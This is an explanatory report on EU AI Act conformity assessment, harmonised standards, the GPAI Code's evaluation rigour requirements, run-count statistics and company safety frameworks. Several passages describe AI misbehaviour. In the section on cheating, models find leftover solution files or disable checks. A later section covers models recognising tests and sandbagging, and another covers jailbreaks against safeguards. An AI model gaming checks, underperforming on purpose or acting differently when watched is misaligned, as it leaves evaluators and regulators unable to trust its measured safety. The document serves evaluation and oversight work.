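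Notifying authorities monitor the notified bodies they have designated and can restrict, suspend or withdraw a designation. The Commission can investigate if it doubts a notified body's competence. When a notified body loses its designation, any certificates it should not have issued cease to be valid. Its other certificates can remain valid for nine months if a national authority confirms that the systems pose no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them.

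### How long certificates last

Article 44 limits certificates to four years for systems in Annex III and five years for AI in products covered by Annex I. A notified body can renew them for further periods, up to the same limits, after reassessing the system. If the body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the provider corrects the problem by a set deadline. The provider can appeal the decision.

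A certificate can also stop covering a system that has changed. Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment after any "substantial modification", even if the same customer keeps using the system. Replacing the stadium software's face recognition model with another supplier's would probably count. For systems that keep learning after sale, the Act exempts changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment. If the company had stated then how far the software could adjust itself to new cameras, adjustments within those limits would not require another assessment.

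### Cybersecurity evidence from other laws

A provider can also satisfy part of Article 15 with evidence produced under another law. Under Article 42, a system with a certificate from an EU cybersecurity scheme cited in the Official Journal is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements the certificate covers. The Omnibus added a route through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's 2024 law on the security of digital products. A high-risk system that meets the relevant conditions of that act is "deemed to comply" with the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that its declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act covers them.

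These provisions save providers from proving the same thing twice. Providers must still show that their system is accurate, since software that is well protected against hackers can mistake one spectator for another.

### Where the standards stand in late 2026

JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, is writing the standards for high-risk systems. The first to be published was EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July 2026. The October publication date sometimes given is therefore wrong, though it may refer to a national edition.

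The standard gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that an annex to each standard maps its clauses to the legal provisions it supports, and that independent consultants appointed by the Commission check the mapping.

According to EVS, the Estonian standards body, EN 18286 mainly helps companies meet Article 17, which requires a quality management system. Following the standard does not show that a system meets Articles 9 to 15, because a company can have excellent procedures for testing face recognition and still sell software that recognises faces badly. It also would not allow the stadium company to assess itself.

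Standards on risk management, cybersecurity, logging and other subjects are to follow. The planned standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, matters most for evaluation evidence, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe it as still in preparation. AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisor, offers providers a legally non-binding guide to conformity assessment.

To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to skip the final vote on a standard if its public enquiry is positive. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary, and states that the next version will deal with comments from the enquiry. A first edition may therefore reach providers with known objections unresolved, which is a drawback if courts and authorities will presume that following it is enough to comply.

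### What a standard may leave undefined

A finished standard may still not specify how good a provider's results must be. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) points out that Article 15 requires robustness without giving metrics or acceptable limits. It argues that robustness has no meaning until the provider specifies which aspect of performance must stay stable and which disturbances it must withstand. The answers depend on the use, the data and the type of model. The stadium software might have to handle rain, poor light and scarves, and perhaps people who disguise themselves. A medical scanner's software must instead handle different machines and radiation doses.

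Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues make a similar argument about accuracy. They identify four choices: which metrics to use, how to balance them, which data to measure them on, and what result is good enough. Their example is an app that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, with a claimed accuracy of 99.8 per cent. Melanoma is so rare that an app that always answered "no cancer" could score about as well.

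The same problem would affect the stadium. Suppose 50,000 spectators arrive, 10 of them banned, and the software recognises 99 per cent of banned people and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It will correctly flag about 10 banned people and wrongly flag about 50 others. Its accuracy is 99.9 per cent, yet five out of six alarms are false. The company could reduce false alarms by requiring a closer match, but the software would miss more banned people. Setting that threshold means deciding how many innocent people stewards may stop for each banned person they find, which is not a technical question.

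Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect prEN 18229-2 to describe how to select, measure and document metrics, but not to set acceptable levels of performance. Standards committees usually avoid such value judgements, and scientists have not agreed on acceptable error rates across so many uses. If they are right, a provider could get a presumption of conformity by following a sound procedure while choosing its own performance thresholds. Article 9 offers only limited protection because it requires the provider to set thresholds before testing but does not specify how strict they must be.

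Other industries do set numerical targets for evidence. Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran (2025), in *Navigating the EU AI Act*, describe how manufacturers validate inspection methods for high-risk medical devices such as pacemakers and heart valves. A typical target for the riskiest inspections is 95 per cent confidence that the method detects 99 per cent of defects. If the test allows no misses, the number of defective items needed is

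n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(reliability) = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 299

A method that detected only 99 per cent of defects would have less than a 5 per cent chance of finding all 299. An assessor can easily check whether a manufacturer ran enough tests, but the calculation assumes that the test items resemble those on the production line. A similar test on 299 faces photographed at noon would give little evidence of how a system performs on a wet evening, so an agreed sample size would not answer the objection of Tamponi and colleagues.

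### An attempted self-certification

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, tried to carry out a complete assessment of a biometric system. They chose the software behind an art installation that changes a film according to the viewer's facial expression, captured by webcam. The Act lists emotion recognition as high-risk. Because no complete set of harmonised standards was available, they used a catalogue of assessment questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue covers six subjects, and they assessed two of them, reliability and fairness.

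The researchers first rebuilt the original model, which sorted faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise. It was right about 54 per cent of the time, but further tests showed that its average confidence in its answers was only 27 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent it would have if it rated all four emotions equally likely. The original documentation had reported accuracy but not confidence. The training images also lacked information on age, gender and race, so the researchers could not assess fairness.

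They then built a larger model, added images and labelled them by demographic group. The results were better:

| Measure | Original model | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54% | 68% |
| Confidence | 27% | 79% |
| Accuracy for women / men | not measured | 70% / 66% |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 or over | not measured | 46% |

The researchers concluded that the improved model met the catalogue's criteria for both subjects. Its accuracy exceeded their minimum of 60 per cent, and they accepted a gap of almost eight percentage points between racial groups. They did not fix the poor result for older people, because they could not find more training images and did not expect many older visitors.

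The exercise clearly improved the software, but the pass is weak evidence that it is reliable. If the 79 per cent confidence and 68 per cent accuracy figures describe the same images, the model is overconfident, so the rise in confidence is not necessarily an improvement. The fairness result depends on the researchers' judgement of which gaps and which visitors matter. Another assessor could have failed the same model on the same figures, and Article 15 would not settle the disagreement.

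Autischer and colleagues do not claim compliance with the Act. The catalogue is not a harmonised standard, and completing it does not replace a conformity assessment, a quality management system or monitoring after sale. Even a perfect result on all six subjects would not have been enough, because a provider of an emotion recognition system must involve a notified body as long as no suitable standards or common specifications exist.

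### Layered standards and assurance cases

Bisconti and Galisai accept that a general AI standard cannot set useful thresholds for every use. They propose that general standards define methods and the form of the evidence, while a separate profile for each sector sets the thresholds. For example, a general standard might describe how to test a model on unfamiliar data. The profile for hospital triage would set the minimum share of sick patients the model must detect, and the profile for railways would set different limits. Tamponi and colleagues also favour a layered approach, with a shared collection of tests to which providers could add new methods.

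An AI model can give different answers to the same question. Bisconti and Galisai therefore also propose that laboratories check whether measured properties, such as the error rate, stay stable when conditions vary slightly, and report the remaining variation. This is a sensible definition of a repeatable test, and notified bodies could apply it now.

Layered standards are most promising for products that already have their own safety rules. The Omnibus requires the Commission to request standards that help manufacturers meet the AI Act and their product laws together, and medical regulators have long experience deciding which errors are tolerable. The stadium company is in a harder position because someone would have to write a profile for face recognition in crowds and decide how many false alarms are acceptable, and standards committees tend to avoid such decisions.

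Until such a profile exists, an assurance case could make the provider's choices easier to examine. An assurance case is a structured argument that connects each claim about a system to its evidence and states the remaining risk. The stadium company might claim that wrongful stops will be rare, and support this with its measured false alarm rate, the expected crowd size and the check by two people. A notified body could accept the measurement but object that tired stewards will approve almost every match the software suggests. The company would then have to test the stewards as well as the software.

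## What makes an evaluation strong enough to rely on

Article 55 does not specify how good an evaluation must be. For companies that have signed the Code, the standard is mainly in Appendix 3 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The appendix requires "high scientific and technical rigour", which the glossary defines as internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. It also has requirements for elicitation, tests of safeguards, and the staff, access and time that evaluation teams need.

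Appendix 3 applies to the full risk assessment that a developer must complete before release. During training, a developer can run lighter tests that don't have to meet the appendix's requirements, such as automated benchmarks at set intervals. A developer can use those early scores to detect signs that a model is becoming dangerous, but cannot justify release with them alone.

The Code defines "state of the art" as going beyond best practice, which it defines as the methods that providers of such models accept as the best. A developer therefore cannot defend a weak test by showing that its competitors use the same one. However, a recital allows a less advanced method if that method conclusively rules out the risk. For example, the developer of a video generator that cannot produce readable text has little need for a laboratory study to show that the model cannot teach chemistry.

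### Internal validity

Under the glossary, an evaluation has internal validity if its results are "as accurate as scientifically possible in the evaluation setting" and free from methodological flaws that could undermine them. Suppose a developer asks its model 100 questions about growing dangerous viruses, and 83 of its answers are marked correct. The score would be misleading if the training data had contained the questions, if the answer key had mistakes, or if the model had looked up the answers online.

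The Code lists ways to demonstrate internal validity, including large enough samples, adequate statistical power (the chance that a study detects a real effect), repeated runs under varied conditions, and close reading of what the model did. If people grade the answers, the developer can hide which model wrote each one and report how often the graders agree. To keep test questions out of training data, testers can mark the file that contains them with a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps developers find the file and remove it.

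A developer can check its own result by rewording the questions, shuffling the answers or replacing the grader to see whether the same model's score changes. It can also keep some questions private, as Canada's industry ministry (ISED) recommends in its note *What information should AI evaluators share?* A model that gets 83 of 100 public questions right but only 60 of 100 equally difficult private ones has probably seen the public ones before.

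Automated grading needs a separate check because the grader is often another language model and can make systematic mistakes. The July 2026 guide *Best Practice* recommends comparing the automated grades with human ones on a representative sample. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public AI institutes in nine countries and the EU.

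### When the model cheats

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In June 2026 METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated.

A model can cheat by finding a solution file that the testers left behind, or by disabling the check that would have failed its work. Counting such an attempt as a success raises the time horizon, and counting it as a failure lowers it. Neither choice is clearly right, because the attempt doesn't show whether the model could do the task honestly.

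The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, so a report that gave only one would leave out most of what readers need. METR had also warned in May that its tasks do not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so only the lowest figure is within the usable range.

Such a result can still support a decision. If a company's rules required stronger safeguards above 8 hours, all three figures would trigger them. If the threshold were 40 hours, the test could not show whether the model exceeded it, and the company would need tasks on which the model cannot cheat. OpenAI recommends that evaluation reports explain which claim the test was meant to support and how the evaluators checked for reward hacking, its term for this kind of exploit.

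### How many runs a conclusion needs

Even a test without flaws covers only a sample of the questions that someone might ask. ISED works through a score of 83 out of 100 and gets a 95 per cent confidence interval of 74 to 89 per cent. Broadly, the model's true success rate on questions of that kind could plausibly lie anywhere in that range. One common formula for the limits, the Wilson interval, is

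[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of questions or runs, and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has reported 3 successes in 10 runs in one case and 6 in 10 in another. The formula gives wide intervals for both:

| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 11% to 60% |
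| 6 of 10 | 60% | 31% to 83% |
| 83 of 100 | 83% | 74% to 89% |
| 87 of 100 | 87% | 79% to 92% |

Comparing two results directly is safer than checking whether their intervals overlap, because overlapping intervals do not prove that the results are compatible. Fisher's exact test assumes that both sets of runs had the same underlying success rate. Under that assumption, and given 9 successes in 20 runs overall, chance would produce a gap of three or more successes about 37 per cent of the time. The two AISI results therefore do not differ reliably, but they do not show that the underlying rates are equal either. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference between 30 and 60 per cent, AISI would need about 42 runs in each set.

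The scores of 83 and 87 do not differ reliably, even if both models answered the same questions. The evidence for a difference would be strongest if the better model correctly answered every question the other did, plus four more. Even then, if the models were equally good, the same model would get all four of those questions right by chance one time in eight.

Three successes in ten attempts are still strong evidence that the model can do the task at all. A single genuine success is enough to show that, and for a dangerous task, an authority may not need to know anything more.

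Showing that something does not happen takes many more runs. If a model fails with probability p in each independent run, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that the clean runs leave plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3/n

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
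| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A developer needs 299 runs without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 1 per cent. Medical device manufacturers get the same number from this formula. If one run fails, the developer needs 473 runs in total to support the same claim.

The runs must also be independent. A developer that tries 30 prompts ten times each has 300 runs, but if the model always responds to a given prompt the same way, the developer has only 30 separate observations. The upper bound is then almost 10 per cent. In its report AI 800-3, NIST, the US standards institute, recommends handling this problem with generalised linear mixed models, which estimate separately how much results vary between questions. NIST applied them to 22 language models on three benchmarks and concluded that the mixed models often measure uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

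### A trial that found no difference

In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial with 153 novices in biology. They found no significant difference between participants who worked with AI models and those who worked without them. This is some reassurance, but it means only that chance could explain the gap between the groups, so the models may still have helped.

The size of effect that a trial this large can miss depends on how many people succeed without help. If 10 per cent do, and the two groups are equal in size, the trial would detect a doubling to 20 per cent only about four times in ten. It would have an 80 per cent chance of a significant result if the models raised the rate to about 28 per cent. An authority worried about bioweapons would care about much smaller effects.

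A developer that wants to show that its model is harmless must state before the study the largest uplift it would accept, say five percentage points, and show that the upper end of the confidence interval lies below that limit. With a 10 per cent success rate in both groups, this would take roughly 900 participants, nearly six times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

The same reasoning applies to the Code's rule that a developer can skip some steps if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. A benchmark with only a few questions cannot show this, because it would probably fail to distinguish the two models even if the new one were considerably more dangerous.

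### External validity

Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, so their result gives little information about models released a year later. This limits the result's external validity, which the glossary relates to whether results can serve as "a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment".

The Code allows a developer to demonstrate external validity by documenting the test environment, how it differs from the real world and how varied it is. This documentation is necessary but weak evidence. For example, a developer could accurately report that its virus questions are multiple choice, whereas a real attacker would have to work with cells and equipment, but that would not help anyone predict how well the attacker would do.

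A more demanding check is whether the score predicts performance outside the test. If the developer believes that a score of 83 per cent means the model can guide a beginner through a laboratory procedure, it can give beginners a harmless procedure and see whether they complete it with the model's help. If they fail, the benchmark measures textbook knowledge and overstates the practical help. A benchmark can also understate that help, for instance if the test excluded the search tools that real users have.

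An evaluation can also lose external validity over time. Under Measure 7.6, a developer must update its Model Report if new developments materially undermine the external validity of its evaluations. For example, someone might publish software that connects the model to laboratory robots. The model would be unchanged, but the old score would no longer indicate what people can do with it. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model's capabilities, behaviour and tools have stayed the same.

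### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently when something in the prompt suggests that it is being tested. This is called evaluation awareness, and it can distort results. The model may behave better than it would in real use, or it may deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Appendix 3.2 requires developers to use state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk of such deception.

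Suppose a model would misuse its access to a company's computers in 5 per cent of real tasks, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80 per cent of the tests, the developer will observe misuse in about 1 per cent of them. If it recognises all of them, the developer could run 299 tests without observing misuse and conclude that the misuse rate is below 1 per cent. More tests would not correct the mistake, because the model would recognise those too.

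Testers can search a model's written reasoning for remarks that it is being tested. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends reporting any such remarks and discussing how they affect the result. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and researchers have no established way to measure unspoken awareness.

Testers can also vary the cues by telling the model in half of the runs that it is being tested, then comparing its behaviour across the two halves. A clear difference shows that awareness of the test affects behaviour. A lack of difference is harder to interpret, since the model may have recognised the test in both halves. Monitoring after release provides a better comparison because the tasks are real, but by then the model can cause real harm.

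Evaluation awareness mainly weakens reassuring results. A model that writes working attack code in a test can write it, whether or not it recognised the test. An authority can therefore accept evidence of danger from a test the model recognised, but give good behaviour in the same test much less weight.

### Reproducibility

An evaluation is reproducible if the same data, code and conditions give consistent results. The Code accepts several ways of showing this, such as having an independent team successfully repeat the evaluation, or securely releasing the data, code and documentation to the AI Office. Evaluators can test reproducibility by giving all of this material to competent people who had no part in the work. If their result falls outside the stated uncertainty, the material is missing something that affects the score.

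Small undocumented changes to an evaluation can make it impossible to repeat. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's report on its o3 model. OpenAI replaced the multiple-choice questions in a published benchmark on laboratory protocols with open-ended ones, to make the test harder and more realistic. This may well have improved the test, but outsiders cannot interpret the new score without a good description of the change.

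Technical settings also affect results. A model's answers can vary even when testers set its randomness to zero, and companies that host the same model may run it with different memory limits or in compressed form. Evaluators should therefore record the model version, the host and all settings, and keep complete logs.

Tests about weapons are hard to report openly because a full description could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a public AI safety institute, and publish a statement from it. The AI Office can receive such material directly. Repeating a test will not reveal every flaw, because a grader that accepts vague answers will accept them again.

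### Elicitation

Appendix 3.2 requires "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation", so that the evaluation measures the full range of what a model can do. The developer must at least match the skills of the attackers in its risk scenarios and give the model the tools it would have in expected use. Elicitation methods include better prompts, more computing time per answer, extra training, and scaffolding, which is software that lets a model plan its work and use tools.

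The number of attempts a model is given can greatly change the result. A model that solves a task in 5 per cent of attempts has a 40 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, and a 99 per cent chance in a hundred. An attacker who can recognise a correct solution can keep trying, so a developer that reports only single-attempt results would understate the danger.

Attackers' abilities also depend on how the developer releases the model. Anyone who downloads a model such as Muse Glimmer can train it further to remove its refusals. If the developer tested only the public version, with its refusals intact, the tests would not match what attackers can do.

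One way to check elicitation is to give a fresh team a fixed budget and ask it to beat the reported score. If it succeeds within a few days, the original testers did too little. Developers can also plot the score against the computing time they allowed. If the score is still rising at the longest time tested, the reported score is only a lower limit.

Testers can also overdo elicitation by adjusting prompts until the model does well on the questions used for the reported result. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It recommends using a handful of questions for first experiments, 70 to 80 per cent of the set for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent only for the final result.

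Splitting the questions in this way makes the final score less precise. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its score is 71 to 87 per cent. If the tester sets aside only 25 questions for the final run and the model answers 20 correctly, the interval widens to 61 to 91 per cent. The suggested shares are a rule of thumb, and a very large question set needs a smaller share for tuning. Question sets on dangerous subjects are rarely that large, because experts must write and check each question.

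### Safeguards under attack

A developer can argue that its model lacks the knowledge needed to make a weapon, or that safeguards prevent the model from revealing it. Because the second argument depends entirely on safeguards, Appendix 3.3 links the depth of testing to how far the developer's case relies on them. The tests must include adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking, in which a user words a request to get around the model's restrictions. The developer must also consider whether anyone has already bypassed the safeguards and how likely they are to weaken in future.

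A low failure rate offers little protection against a persistent attacker. If a safeguard fails in 1 per cent of independent attempts, an attacker has a 63 per cent chance of getting through in 100 attempts and a 95 per cent chance in 299. A developer would also need 299 test runs without a failure to claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 per cent.

Real attackers do better than this because they learn from each refusal and share what works. Their attempts are not independent, so the upper bound of 3/n does not apply to them. A thousand failed attacks with known methods put no statistical limit on how often a new method would succeed.

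A developer should describe the red team as carefully as the results. A report that a red team found nothing means much more if the team had six skilled people, a month, full knowledge of the safeguards and permission to retrain the model. The time to the first successful attack is also informative, provided the developer then fixes the weakness and lets the team try again. A developer with several safeguards should test them both separately and together, since otherwise it may not notice that only one of them is stopping attacks.

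### Staff, access and time

Appendix 3.4 requires teams that combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question. The indicative qualifications are a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, having developed a recognised evaluation method, or three years' work in a relevant field. These are rough signs of competence. A virologist with excellent publications can still write a bad benchmark, so the team also needs people who know how language models fail.

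The evaluation team must have adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Without that version, testers might mistake a refusal for an inability to answer. The developer must also provide earlier test results, enough computing power for repeated runs, and engineers who can fix bugs that would lower the score. Independent external evaluators are entitled to the same kinds of resources.

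Under the Code, a period of "at least 20 business days" is appropriate for most risks and methods. This period must cover designing or adapting the tests, finding errors, running the tests and analysing the results. The figure is indicative, so a team repeating a familiar benchmark might reasonably need less time, while a new uplift study will usually need far more.

An assessor can check the period by looking at when the team received the model version intended for release, when it got its last result and when managers decided to launch. A developer might give the team 20 days with an early version, then train the model further and release it within the week, which would meet the 20-day requirement but defeat its purpose. McCaslin and colleagues also want reports to state how long the developer allowed for interpreting the results before deployment.

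### What the Model Report must disclose

Measure 7.3 determines how much of this evidence reaches the AI Office. The Model Report must contain all evaluation results that are relevant to understanding the systemic risks. A developer therefore may not run a test five times and send only the most favourable result. It must also provide:

- how it ran and scored each evaluation, and what the tasks were;
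- how it elicited the model's abilities;
- how the scores compare with human performance, where this applies, and between model versions and test settings;
- the level of risk with the safeguards in place, compared with the fully elicited model;
- what access and resources the internal and external teams had.

Comparisons with human performance need particular care. *Position* (2025) examined 115 human baselines used in evaluations of large AI models and identified shortcomings in how researchers produce them. A claim that a model "beats experts" at virology means little if the experts were students, or if they had ten minutes per question and no internet access.

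The developer must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection prevents the developer from choosing the five neatest examples. Officials can use the samples to see what the questions look like and whether the grading seems sensible, but five are far too few to find rare problems. If the model cheated in 10 per cent of runs, five random samples would include at least one such run only 41 per cent of the time. If all five samples are clean, officials can be 95 per cent confident only that a problem affects no more than about 45 per cent of the outputs.

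The AI Office can ask for a sufficiently large number of further samples. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a problem, it would need 29 samples if the problem affects one run in ten, and 299 if it affects one in a hundred. The developer must also supply individual runs that materially affect the understanding of a risk, whether or not the random selection picked them.

If the AI Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the company may send the full report up to 15 business days late. In the meantime, it sends an interim report with its justification for the release and any material changes to the wider risk landscape. The interim report need not contain the material in Measure 7.3, so for up to three weeks the Office may have the developer's argument, and users may have the model, without the test results behind the argument.

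The public sees less than the AI Office does. Companies must publish a summary of the Model Report only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. So outside scientists will often be unable to check results the Office has accepted.

### What the technical guidance adds

Researchers had proposed much of this before the Code existed. Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) argued that evaluations under the AI Act should have internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability. The Code requires the first three but leaves out portability. Several later documents give more practical detail than the Code.

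RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) is the closest thing to a companion guide for Appendix 3. It has the same three aims and lists providers under the AI Act among its intended readers. It also covers human uplift studies, which the other guides mostly leave out. NIST opened its draft AI 800-2 for comment in January 2026 with *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers only automated benchmarks. The international guide of July 2026 builds on that draft and adds more on elicitation. STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues developed in consultation with 23 experts, covers what developers should publish about chemical and biological benchmarks.

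| Document | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | Uplift studies and benchmarks, from design to documentation | Detailed suggestions for other methods, such as red-teaming |
| NIST, AI 800-2 (draft) | Choosing, running, analysing and reporting automated benchmarks | Other types of evaluation |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Choosing existing automated tests, elicitation, running them and finding errors | Interpretation of results, red-teaming, AI agents, uplift studies |
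| McCaslin and colleagues, STREAM | Reporting of chemical and biological benchmarks | The quality of the evaluation itself |

STREAM is stricter than Measure 7.3 on several points. A developer that follows it reports the uncertainty of its scores and the number of runs, neither of which Measure 7.3 expressly lists. The developer also states which results would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent, says whether it registered its criteria in advance, and discloses notable disagreements about what the results mean. These disagreements would be especially valuable to the AI Office, since a dissenting expert inside the company may know where the evidence is weak.

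These documents can support a developer's claim that its methods are rigorous, although none is a harmonised standard. The international guide probably influences EU officials most because the EU belongs to the group that wrote it, but the guide is meant mainly for outside evaluators.

The largest gap concerns AI agents, which carry out long tasks with tools. RAND's cross-cutting suggestions may help with them, but the international guide excludes them and refers readers to other sources. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the group will pay particular attention to agents in its next work. An agent that usually succeeds but fails unpredictably may be more dangerous than its average score suggests. Citing a study of 14 models across more than 500 benchmark runs, Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, has urged NIST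 to include reliability in AI 800-2.

### How much evidence is enough

The guides explain how to measure a failure rate but not which rate is acceptable. STREAM calls for the developer to report its threshold but does not set one. The Code requires measurable risk tiers and a safety margin, but the developer chooses both and has to justify them. Two companies could therefore run the same 299 tests with no failures, and one could release its model while the other held its model back because it had promised to rule out a failure rate of 0.1 per cent.

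The guides also set no minimum number of runs and no point at which a developer may stop trying to elicit more from a model. The international guide recommends calculating the sample size in advance and balancing it against cost, but it does not specify what evaluators with little money should drop first. Researchers from the AI Office and the Commission's Joint Research Centre have studied this balance. As the European Commission (2026) describes their work, each evaluation method has a curve relating its effectiveness to its burden on the developer. The curves can show that one method is more effective than another for the same burden, but someone still has to decide how much burden a given level of risk justifies.

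Conflicting results are harder still. A new model might outscore virologists on a benchmark, while an older trial found no significant help for beginners. The trial studied real people, but it used weaker models and had too few participants to detect a modest effect. The benchmark tests the new model, but answering questions is easier than working in a laboratory. The high score should prompt a new, larger trial rather than be dismissed because of the old one. Neither Appendix 3 nor the four guides has a rule for resolving such conflicts or for deciding how far to discount good behaviour from a model that may have recognised the test.

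A developer can reduce disputes by writing down, before it sees any scores, which result would stop the release and how many runs it needs to detect that result. If it sets the threshold afterwards, the AI Office has good reason to suspect that the developer chose one it knew would allow the release.

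## How companies' own safety frameworks accept or reject evidence

A developer can use its frontier safety framework to specify which results would stop a release. The framework pairs each capability threshold, such as the ability to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help, with the safeguards the company will need if a model reaches it. After testers evaluate a model, someone judges whether it has crossed the threshold, and a manager or committee signs off on the safeguards and the release.

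### From test score to sign-off

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) illustrates these steps for an imaginary company, though METR does not recommend copying it. In the example, a model reaches a cyber threshold when it can solve half of the hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. The company runs lighter tests during training, for instance each time effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) doubles.

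Before developing a model that reaches the threshold, the company must protect the model's weights against most malicious attackers. Before releasing the model, the company must check the identity of customers who want access to its advanced hacking abilities.

The difficult step is judging whether the model has crossed the threshold. If the company has 40 suitable challenges and the model solves 18, the score of 45 per cent is below the threshold. But the 95 per cent Wilson interval runs from 31 to 60 per cent, so the model's true success rate could easily be above 50 per cent. For a test of this size, the possible results divide as follows:

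| Challenges solved, out of 40 | What the result supports |
|---|---|
| 13 or fewer | The model is below the threshold |
| 14 to 26 | Either conclusion is possible |
| 27 or more | The model is above the threshold |

Whether a company adds safeguards often depends on where it places the burden of proof. If a model solved between 14 and 26 challenges, a company that adds safeguards unless a test rules out danger would add them, while a company that adds them only when a test proves danger would not. With 400 challenges, this range would shrink to between 181 and 219, but eight-hour hacking challenges are expensive to write, so few companies are likely to have that many.

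### The Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; version effective from July 2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), and the third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025, updated April 2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | Developers should make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely | Once a model reaches a threshold, the company must show that its safeguards are sufficient | Once a model reaches a threshold, the company must justify release with a safety case |
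| What rules a capability out | No fixed test; the company weighs the evidence as a whole | Automated tests with indicative cut-offs, followed by closer investigation | Early-warning tests with an alert level set below the threshold |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, under the 2025 version | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | The company's governance bodies |
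| What outsiders review | Risk Reports, with an outside review for the most capable models | Capabilities or safeguards, where OpenAI considers it warranted and feasible | Evaluations or safeguards, where the company considers it appropriate |

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a more definite rule. It allowed release if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if the company had put the required safeguards in place and repeated the capability assessment. The first condition would have been hard to meet for a model in the undecided range.

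The "strong argument" standard is more flexible and is one of Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to meet some of these recommendations on its own, but does not promise to follow all of them regardless of what its competitors do. The policy lists Anthropic's firmer plans in a separate column, so anyone citing it as evidence of what Anthropic must do needs to know which column a statement is in.

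Outside review at Anthropic has become somewhat stronger. Since April 2026, according to the company's log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, can request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. This makes it harder for managers to choose a friendly reviewer, although the company still writes the report under review.

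According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the Code also requires signatories to assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and to describe the allocation in their frameworks. Separating these roles matters most when a test result is ambiguous, because an executive who wants to launch the model may let the launch date influence how they interpret the result.

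### "Cannot rule out" and "did not reach"

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. In the 2025 framework, a model at this level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI said only that its evidence was not good enough to exclude this, and did not claim that Astra could do it.

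The distinction mattered in practice because OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, but for a High model, the next level down, only before release. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September it designated Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity, and two days later it began a limited release. The framework permits the release of a dangerous model if the company considers the safeguards sufficient.

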